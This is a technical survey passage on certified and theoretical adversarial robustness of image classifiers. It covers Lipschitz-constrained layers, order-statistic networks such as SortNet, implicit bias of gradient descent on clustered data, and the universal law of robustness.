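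Attention is hard to fit into this scheme. A standard attention layer multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input, so its sensitivity is unbounded over all possible inputs. For images with bounded pixel values, the sensitivity is finite but can be very large. Researchers have built attention layers with bounded sensitivity, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

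### Constraint or penalty?

The first attempts to control the constant layer by layer used a penalty. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, kept ordinary layers and pulled each weight matrix W towards orthogonality. Up to a constant, the term they added to the loss is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^{\top}W-I\|_F^2,$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They reported high clean accuracy and better resistance to adversarial examples. Unlike a penalty on input gradients, which acts only at the training pictures, this term acts on the weights and so on the function everywhere.

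Brau and colleagues show that this penalty is close to a hard constraint. With a suitable step size, one training step on the penalty alone changes a stretch factor s of the matrix to s(3 − s²)/2. Repeated steps take a factor of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. Repeating this step is a standard algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. Parseval networks in effect stop the algorithm early, and the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality again at every update. Running the algorithm to convergence inside the layer would turn the penalty into an architectural constraint.

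Stopping early leaves small errors that multiply across layers. If each of 32 layers stretches its input by up to a factor of 1.05, the product bound is 4.8, and every certified radius is 4.8 times smaller than for a 1-Lipschitz network with the same gaps. A penalty can still lead to a valid certificate, because an engineer can measure each layer's stretch after training and divide the gaps by the product.

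In practice the penalty does almost as well as the constraint. Hu and colleagues list results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with generated images. At a perturbation radius of 36/255, the network with a penalty on its layers' constants has 78.1% certified accuracy, compared with 78.3% for block reflector layers and 77.7% for Cayley layers. The comparison is not exact, because the penalised network has 83 million parameters and the other two have 68 million. Still, enforcing the bound inside the layer seems to have little advantage as long as the constant is measured correctly afterwards.

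Measuring a network's sensitivity correctly takes care. The usual method for estimating a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and colleagues formally checked the code for one certifier. Exploiting flaws in that code made it report certified robustness on 98.42% of MNIST test digits at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. The same concern applies to *LipNeXt*, because it trains with reduced numerical precision and fully restores the orthogonality of its matrices only once per pass through the data.

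### Do ℓ∞ attacks call for new layers?

The most direct theoretical case for new building blocks concerns ℓ∞ attacks. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) defines a standard Lipschitz network as one made of weighted sums and activations that act on each value separately. Every layer must be 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, so the absolute weights of each unit sum to at most 1. The certified ℓ∞ radius is half the gap between the top two scores.

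Zhang and colleagues consider data in which each of d inputs is 0 or 1. Any two different examples are an ℓ∞ distance of 1 apart, so a nearest-neighbour classifier has a certified radius of ½. But they prove that for every non-constant labelling rule that depends only on how many inputs are 1, there is a dataset on which standard Lipschitz networks have a certified radius of at most 1/(2d). For a CIFAR-10 image, where d is 3,072, this limit is about 0.00016, or about 1/24 of one step on the 0–255 pixel scale.

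The same limit holds for the rule OR, which outputs 1 if any input is 1. The network must separate the all-zero example from the d examples that contain a single 1. For any unit, we can sum the absolute differences between its value on the all-zero example and its value on each of the others. This total is 1 for an input, because each input changes in only one of the d examples. The next layer can't raise the total, since each unit's absolute weights add up to at most 1, and neither can a 1-Lipschitz activation. The total for a class score is therefore also at most 1, whatever the depth or width, and the average difference is at most 1/d. The gap between two class scores can then change by at most 2/d on average. To classify every example correctly, this change must be at least the sum of the margins on both sides of the boundary, so at least one example has a gap of 1/d or less.

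Taking the largest input escapes the limit. Its value changes from 0 to 1 in all d cases, so the total is d, yet the operation is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. The maximum is an example of an order statistic, the k-th largest of a set of values. An ℓ∞-distance network uses it in every unit:

$$y=\max_i|x_i-w_i|+b.$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that two layers of such units can represent any rule on inputs of 0 and 1. MaxMin also escapes the limit, but it needs more layers because it compares only two values at a time, so the number of inputs compared can at most double with each layer. A MaxMin network needs at least 13 layers to approximate the maximum of 3,072 inputs closely, whereas earlier experiments had used no more than four.

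SortNet sorts the inputs to each unit from largest to smallest and adds them up with weights (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on. Training avoids the slow sorting step by setting each input to zero with probability ρ and taking the largest that remains. On average this gives exactly the weighted sum. With ρ = 0, SortNet can reproduce an ℓ∞-distance network.

The theorem depends on the method used to bound the network's Lipschitz constant. If a and b are not negative, an ordinary ReLU network can compute the larger one as ReLU(b) + ReLU(a − b). This function is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, but each of its two layers has a constant of 2, so multiplying the layer constants gives a bound of 4. Twelve rounds of this can find the largest of 3,072 values. The true constant is still 1, but the product bound is about 17 million. Ordinary layers can therefore express the robust function, but not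 in a form that the layer-by-layer method can certify. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that better methods of bounding the constant would probably avoid their impossibility results.

The theorem also does not cover max pooling, an order statistic that convolutional networks have used for decades. It does not apply to ℓ2 attacks, and it does not show that classifying photographs requires the kind of rule on which standard Lipschitz networks fail.

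Other methods, including interval bound propagation and the much slower optimisation method COLT, can certify ordinary networks, so the experiments allow a direct test. The table gives the certified accuracies that Zhang and colleagues reported under ℓ∞ budgets.

| Network | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin, layer-by-layer bound | 2.0% | not reported | not reported |
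| Ordinary, interval bounds | 93.1% | 52.9% | 35.0% |
| Ordinary, COLT | 85.7% | 60.5% | 27.5% |
| ℓ∞-distance, original training | 92.6% | 50.9% | 33.3% |
| ℓ∞-distance, improved training | 93.2% | 54.1% | 40.1% |
| SortNet | 93.4% | 56.7% | 40.4% |

The failure of MaxMin on MNIST fits the theory. But an ordinary network with interval bounds comes within 0.3 points of SortNet on the same task, and an ordinary network has the best result at 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The new layers are much faster to certify, as SortNet took 8 seconds to certify the test pictures and COLT took about 100,000. They also have the highest certified accuracy at 8/255, by more than five points.

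Part of that lead comes from training. At 8/255, a better training strategy raised the certified accuracy of ℓ∞-distance networks by 6.8 points, and switching to SortNet added another 0.3. At 2/255, the gains were 3.2 and 2.6 points. The evidence supports order statistics as a fast way to obtain ℓ∞ certificates, but it does not show that robustness to ℓ∞ attacks requires order statistics.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

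Most work on Lipschitz networks concerns ℓ2 attacks. *LipNeXt*, from January 2026, appears to have the highest certified accuracies so far. The table compares its CIFAR-10 results with those of earlier networks, all as listed by Hu and colleagues.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Generated images | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley layers, 2021 | 21 | No | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
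| AOL, 2022 | 136 | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| Block reflectors, 2025 | 68 | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| *LipNeXt* | 64 | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| *LipNeXt* | 256 | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Cayley layers, newer recipe | 68 | Yes | 86.7% | 77.7% | 66.9% | 54.3% |
| Block reflectors, 2025 | 68 | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| *LipNeXt* | 512 | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

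On ImageNet, a *LipNeXt* with two billion parameters reaches 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a budget of 36/255. The 3% improvement on earlier work that Hu and colleagues describe holds against the block reflector network trained without generated images, which reaches 37.6%. With generated images, the same design reaches 40.7% with less than a twentieth of *LipNeXt*'s parameters. At the larger budget of 1, *LipNeXt* reaches 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network of 51 million parameters.

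These figures are not comparable with the AutoAttack scores in earlier sections, because certified accuracy is a lower limit on true robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper limit.

The budgets also differ. An ℓ2 change of 36/255 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture moves each colour value by about two thirds of one step on the 0–255 scale. The largest change within the usual ℓ∞ budget has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. An ℓ2 certificate would need a gap of 2.46 to cover that budget, whereas even the certificates in the 108/255 column need a gap of only 0.60. However, the ℓ2 budget is not simply weaker, because it lets the attacker change a single value by 36 steps, more than the ℓ∞ budget allows.

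A comparison within the ℓ2 norm is more informative, though still rough. The public ranking lists an adversarially trained WRN-70-16 with 80.5% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, partly due to extra training images. The best certified accuracy in the table is 55.8%, at a smaller budget of 108/255, or about 0.42. Some of this difference may come from images that are safe from attack within the budget but lack a certificate.

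Loose certificates do not appear to be the main problem for ℓ∞ networks. At 8/255, SortNet has 40.4% certified accuracy and 41.5% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. Networks adversarially trained without extra images have reached over 59% under AutoAttack at the same budget. SortNet's guarantee therefore comes with lower true robust accuracy as well as lower clean accuracy.

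Guarantees do not strictly require special layers either. Randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's outputs over noisy copies of a picture, works with any classifier, and Brau and colleagues point out that the averaging itself limits sensitivity. A suitable transformation of the averaged probabilities has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, where σ is the size of the noise. But the certificate holds only with high probability, and it takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network per picture by Hu and colleagues' estimate, while a Lipschitz network needs one run.

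### How much depends on the loss and the data?

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have tiny gaps, in which case its certificates are valid but useless. The loss has to widen the gaps, and ordinary cross-entropy does this poorly in a network that cannot simply scale up its scores. A common remedy is

$$t\cdot \mathrm{CE}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{F(x)-m\,e_y}{t}\right),\,y\right),$$

where $e_y$ is 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The offset m lowers the true class's score during training, so the network has to win by a wider gap, and √2 times the intended budget is a typical value. The temperature t decides which pictures matter. With two classes, no offset and a gap of 0.2, the cross-entropy is 0.60 at t = 1 but only 0.02 at t = 0.05. A low temperature makes training ignore pictures once they have a modest gap, while a high one keeps widening the gaps everywhere. This raises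 certified accuracy at large budgets and lowers clean accuracy, much as weight decay widens the margins of a linear classifier.

The AOL network in the table shows the effect, with the lowest clean accuracy of all but the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 among the networks trained without generated images. Similarly, Hu and colleagues trained two versions of their largest ImageNet network for different budgets, and their clean accuracies were 57.0% and 41.0%. Lai and colleagues argue that Lipschitz networks have too little capacity to give every picture a wide gap. Their loss therefore puts less weight on pictures whose gap is already wide enough, which leaves more capacity for the rest.

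Training on generated images raised the block reflector network's certified accuracy at 36/255 by 7.7 points, with no increase in network size. Larger networks seem to need such data. When *LipNeXt* grew from 64 to 256 million parameters without generated images, clean accuracy rose but certified accuracy at 108/255 fell by 2.6 points. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert measured that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% certified accuracy.

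The Cayley layer is the clearest example of how much the recipe matters. Its certified accuracy at 36/255 was 61.4% in 2021 and is 77.7% in the newer comparison, which uses a larger network and generated images. The six other ways of controlling the constant in that comparison, including the penalty, range from 76.4% to 78.3%. Changing everything except the layer thus added 16 points, while the choice among layers of similar size changes accuracy by about two.

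## Do robust networks exist that training fails to find?

Layers with bounded sensitivity limit which functions a network can compute. Such a strong restriction may be unnecessary if ordinary networks can already represent robust classifiers but training finds fragile ones instead. Since 2022, several groups have proved that this happens with two-layer ReLU networks on simple clustered data. In these proofs the fragility comes from training, but later work showed that the same training process can find a robust solution with a different activation function.

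### Which solution does gradient descent choose?

A large network can usually fit its training examples with many settings of its weights. Gradient descent favours some of these settings even when the loss contains no regularisation penalty. Researchers call this tendency its implicit bias and have mostly considered it helpful, because the favoured settings tend to classify new examples well.

For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1 and a logistic loss, the bias has a known form. The loss never quite reaches zero, so the weights keep growing after every training example is correct, and only their direction settles. Let f(θ, x) be the score of a two-layer ReLU network, where θ contains all its weights and offsets. Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, proved that this direction approaches a KKT point of the problem

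$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(\theta,x_i)\ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i.$$

A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be the true minimum. The theorem assumes that training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and that the network classifies every training example correctly at some point during training.

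Training therefore tends towards small weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In a linear classifier, the smallest such weights also put the boundary as far as possible from the examples, which is why weight decay made the linear models of Galloway and colleagues more robust. In a network with a hidden layer, the smallest such weights do not always put the boundary as far away as possible.

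### Two networks for the same clusters

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate the conflict with two networks that fit the same data. Their example can be adapted to inputs the size of CIFAR-10 pictures. Take 1,000 very tight clusters in d = 3,072 dimensions, half with each label. The cluster centres μ₁, …, μ₁₀₀₀ are at right angles to one another and have length √d, or about 55.4. Both networks have one neuron per cluster:

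$$f_A(x)=\sum_j y_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{2}{d}\,\mu_j\cdot x-1\right),\qquad f_B(x)=\sum_j y_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{d}\,\mu_j\cdot x\right).$$

At the centre of a cluster, that cluster's neuron outputs 1 and all the others output 0, so both networks give the correct answer with the same score. In network A, the other neurons receive an input of −1, far below the point where they switch on. In network B they receive exactly 0, so even a tiny change can switch them on.

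To fool B on a positive example, an attacker can add 0.002 times each of the 500 negative centres. Each negative neuron then outputs 0.002, and together they cancel the positive neuron's output of 1. This change has an ℓ2 length of only 2.5, and making it slightly longer flips the answer. In A, the same change leaves all 500 neurons switched off. No change shorter than √d/2, or about 27.7, can flip A's answer.

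Yet the implicit bias favours B, because its parameters are smaller. We can shrink a neuron's outgoing weight and enlarge its incoming weights and offset to match without changing the function. With the scaling that minimises ‖θ‖², each neuron adds about 0.04 to ‖θ‖² in B and 2.0 in A. The difference comes almost entirely from the offset of −1. The input vectors are long, so small weights can produce a score of 1, but the offset is not multiplied by the input. Weight decay on all the parameters penalises the same quantity, so it would also favour B.

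### One change that fools every example

Vardi and colleagues proved that, on suitable data, the problem extends to every solution that gradient flow can reach. They consider m nearly orthogonal training examples in d dimensions, each of length √d, with a fixed share of each label. The number of examples m can be at most (d + 1)/(3(q + 1)), where q is the largest absolute inner product between two examples. For exactly orthogonal examples in 3,072 dimensions, the limit is 1,024.

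Under these conditions a network with one neuron per example can withstand changes of order √d. But at every KKT point, whatever the width of the network, a single vector

$$z=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i,\qquad \|z\| = O\!\left(\sqrt{d/m}\right)$$

fools the network on every training example. The attacker subtracts z from positive examples and adds it to negative ones.

The proof uses the fact that each neuron's weights at a KKT point are a weighted sum of the training examples that activate it. Vardi and colleagues first show that every example has a score of exactly 1 or −1. Subtracting z from a positive example cannot raise the input of any neuron that increases the score, and it raises the input of every neuron that decreases the score. Some of these score-decreasing neurons may start below zero, where a small rise has no effect, but the near-orthogonality limits how far below. The first part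 of the move switches them on, and the rest lowers the score from 1 to −1 or less.

The change is short because its effects add up over many neurons. The sum of m nearly orthogonal vectors of length √d has length about √(md), and η only needs to be of order 1/m. Multiplying the two gives a change of length of order √(d/m).

Since z depends only on the training data, it fools every two-layer network that gradient flow could reach on those data. This fits the observation that some adversarial changes work on many pictures and transfer between networks. In experiments with 100 to 1,000 dimensions, Vardi and colleagues used up to d^1.5 random examples, many more than the theorem covers. A single change much shorter than √d still fooled the network on every example whose margin was close to the smallest, and these examples made up at least 92% of the training set. Varying the width from 100 to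 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

The theorem covers only training examples and requires fewer of them than the input dimension d. Frei, Vardi and colleagues removed both limits in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) by assuming that the data form k Gaussian clusters with nearly orthogonal centres. The training set can then be much larger than d, as long as it has at least k(ln d)² examples. They prove that the trained network classifies almost all new examples correctly, but a single change with length of order √(d/k) fools it on almost all of them. A network with one neuron per cluster would withstand changes of length √d/8. With randomly placed centres and about √d clusters, the length of the harmful change grows only as d^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

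Frei and colleagues compare the trained network to a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by the sign of its label. A small step towards any of the k centres changes this classifier's output, and an attacker can combine all these steps. The robust network responds only to the direction of the cluster that contains the example.

These results support the claim that training is at fault, but only for two-layer networks with standard rather than adversarial training. Frei and colleagues also assume so few clusters that a linear classifier can separate the classes, which it cannot do for ordinary photographs. They conjecture that the result holds for many more clusters. With only a few clusters, the input change that fools the trained network is about as large as the one the robust network withstands, so the theorem shows no real weakness.

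### Finer labels or a different activation

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analysed gradient descent from small initial weights, with finite steps, on similar data. They proved that each neuron's weights approach a weighted average of cluster centres, so the network never learns to tell the clusters within a class apart. They also proved that training the same kind of network to identify the individual clusters produces a two-class classifier that withstands input changes of order √d, the best possible. This remedy changes only the labels and keeps the ReLUs.

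Li and colleagues report that finer labels also improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A finer label for a photograph of a dog, for example, would name its breed. ImageNet already divides its pictures into 1,000 fine classes, including many dog breeds, but networks with standard training still have no robust accuracy on it at 4/255. Finer labels alone are therefore not enough for deep networks at the usual budgets.

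Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the original labels and changed the activation instead. For an input x of length 1, a neuron with weights w computes

$$\frac{[\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)]^{r}}{\|w\|^{r-1}}=\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)\,\cos^{\,r-1}(x,w).$$

With r = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU. A higher power weakens the response to inputs that point in a different direction from the weights. If a class has six orthogonal clusters, a neuron that points in their average direction has a cosine of 1/√6 with each centre. Setting r = 3 cuts its output to a sixth of what it is with r = 1.

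The power r also affects what the neuron learns. When training starts from very small weights, the neurons first turn towards particular directions and only then grow. Each active example of the neuron's own class pulls it with a strength proportional to cos^(r−1), where cos is the cosine of the angle between the neuron and the example. Suppose a neuron has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with two orthogonal centres of its class. With r = 1, both centres pull equally, so the neuron turns towards their average. With r = 2, the pulls are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, which matches the neuron's current direction, so it does not turn. With r = 3, the ratio is 0.64 to 0.36, so the neuron turns towards the nearer centre. Separating the clusters therefore requires r greater than 2.

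If the centres have length 1 and there is little noise, a classifier built from class averages withstands ℓ2 changes of up to about 1/√K, where K is the number of clusters, or 0.32 for ten clusters. One built from the individual centres, with r of at least 2, withstands changes of up to about 0.71, half the distance between two centres.

In 2024, Min and Vidal proved these limits only for two classifiers that they constructed by hand. They conjectured that training would reach these classifiers, based on a partial analysis and simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. Li and colleagues proved the ReLU half of the conjecture in their own setting. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025), Min and Vidal then proved that gradient flow with the new activation finds an optimally robust classifier, without training on adversarial examples, when the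 data are a mixture of Gaussians with orthonormal centres.

The evidence from real data is preliminary. Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks to tell even from odd MNIST digits, and to sort photographs into ten arbitrary groups using features from a frozen ResNet-152. Raising the activation's power made both networks more robust without reducing clean accuracy. On MNIST, however, the neurons did not learn the individual digits, so the theory doesn't fully explain the gain. If the power is too high, the neurons barely respond to most inputs and training stalls. Neither experiment trained a deep network with this activation.

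In this setting, a ReLU network with suitable offsets can already represent a robust classifier. The new activation helps by changing which solution training reaches, much as smooth activations made strong gradient penalties trainable. It is a building block, but here it acts as a regulariser. Finer labels also remedy the same failure without changing the layers, so the theorems do not show that either new building blocks or regularisation is the only approach.

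Theory is still mostly limited to two-layer networks and idealised data. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) fully describes gradient flow from small initial weights, but only for two-layer networks and exactly orthogonal data. It leaves clustered data to future work. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) look for suitable clusters in the internal representations of pretrained networks. Photographs may fit the assumptions better in these representations than as raw pixels, but a guarantee about pixels also depends on how much the pretrained layers amplify changes to the input.

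### How many parameters does a robust fit need?

Training can find a robust solution only if the network is large enough to represent one. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied how large that is. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n examples in d dimensions, the labels contain random noise with variance σ², and the mean squared training error is lower than σ² by Δ. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm then satisfies

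$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to constants and logarithms, for inputs of length about 1. The result covers networks of any depth, provided that the weights are not extremely large and the data satisfy isoperimetry. Isoperimetry means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its average value on almost all inputs. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property, and the law also covers mixtures of such distributions.

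The proof is simplest to outline for random labels of 1 and −1. A function with Lipschitz constant L stays close to its average, so it can't take both values often, and it must take one of them with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). If both labels are common, the chance that this function fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). The chance that at least one of N functions fits is at most N times that, and a model with p bounded parameters behaves like a collection of N functions where log N is about p. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L².

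Fitting n training examples in d dimensions takes only about n parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant of order 1 takes about nd. A two-layer network with m neurons has about md parameters, so a smooth fit needs roughly one neuron per example, as in the robust network that Vardi and colleagues constructed. The nd bound is essentially the best possible, because a sum of smooth bumps centred on the training examples fits them this smoothly with n(d + 1) parameters.

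CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 1.5 × 10⁸. The standard WRN-34-10 has 46 million parameters (p), so √(nd/p) is about 1.8, while WRN-70-16 has 267 million, which is more than nd. These numbers are only a rough guide because the bound also multiplies the square root by a constant. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) quotes an explicit version in which this constant is at most about 1/512 for typical isoperimetric data, so the lower bound on WRN-34-10's Lipschitz constant is below 0.004. The law describes how the required network size grows, but it can't be used to determine whether a particular network is large enough.

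The number of pixels probably also overstates the effective dimension, because real pictures vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with this smaller dimension, and prove it for data on some curved surfaces. For MNIST, they take an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which predicts that a robust network needs between 10⁶ and 10⁷ parameters. In the experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative.

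"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that a robust ImageNet network needs 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, assuming 14 million pictures and an effective dimension of a few thousand. It suggests that robust networks may not exist yet because current ones are too small. The paper also cites another group's estimate of about 40 dimensions, which would lower the requirement to about 6 × 10⁸ parameters, within the range of existing networks. Using the usual 1,000-class training set, with about 1.3 million pictures, would lower it by another factor of ten.

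The law also requires label noise. Without noise, a smooth function with few parameters might fit the data perfectly, and no lower bound on size could hold. Benchmark labels are mostly correct, so Bubeck and Sellke tentatively treat the error that good models still make on new pictures as the noise. The bound need not apply to a network if training stops before the network fits the noise, so early stopping, a form of regularisation, can partly substitute for size. The bound still applies when a large network is trained and then compressed into a small one.

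This condition matters when training data are added. Using 50 million generated images raises nd to about 1.5 × 10¹¹ and the square root for WRN-70-16 from below 1 to 24. If the network had to fit the noise in all those images, the extra data should have made it more sensitive. But networks trained on generated images are among the most robust, probably because they do not fit such a large set below its noise level.

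Later work has relaxed several of the assumptions:

- **Weights.** Bubeck and Sellke showed that three-layer networks with unlimited weights can violate the law. For two layers, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves it without any limit on the weights for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations, up to one logarithmic factor.
- **Data.** *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption. As *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes, one of its bounds for general bounded data grows only as n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10 this factor is about 1.004, so it gives almost no information.
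- **Classification.** The original law measures squared error. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves a version for classifiers, which also need about nd parameters to combine low training error with stable predictions. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* covers models with several outputs, such as one score per class.

A large Lipschitz constant doesn't prove that a classifier is fragile on real pictures, because the constant is the steepest slope anywhere, including where there are no real pictures. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data with an extremely small average squared gradient. Their law therefore gives the minimum size a network needs for a small Lipschitz constant, and a small constant is a stricter requirement than high robust accuracy.

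Making a network larger is also not enough. The theorem of Frei and colleagues holds at every width, so adding neurons does not make standard training produce a robust network on their clusters. The same seems to hold for photographs. Paiton and colleagues measured a WRN-70-16 after standard training, and its decision boundary was about as close to the pictures as a ResNet-50's, even though the WRN-70-16 has more than nd parameters.
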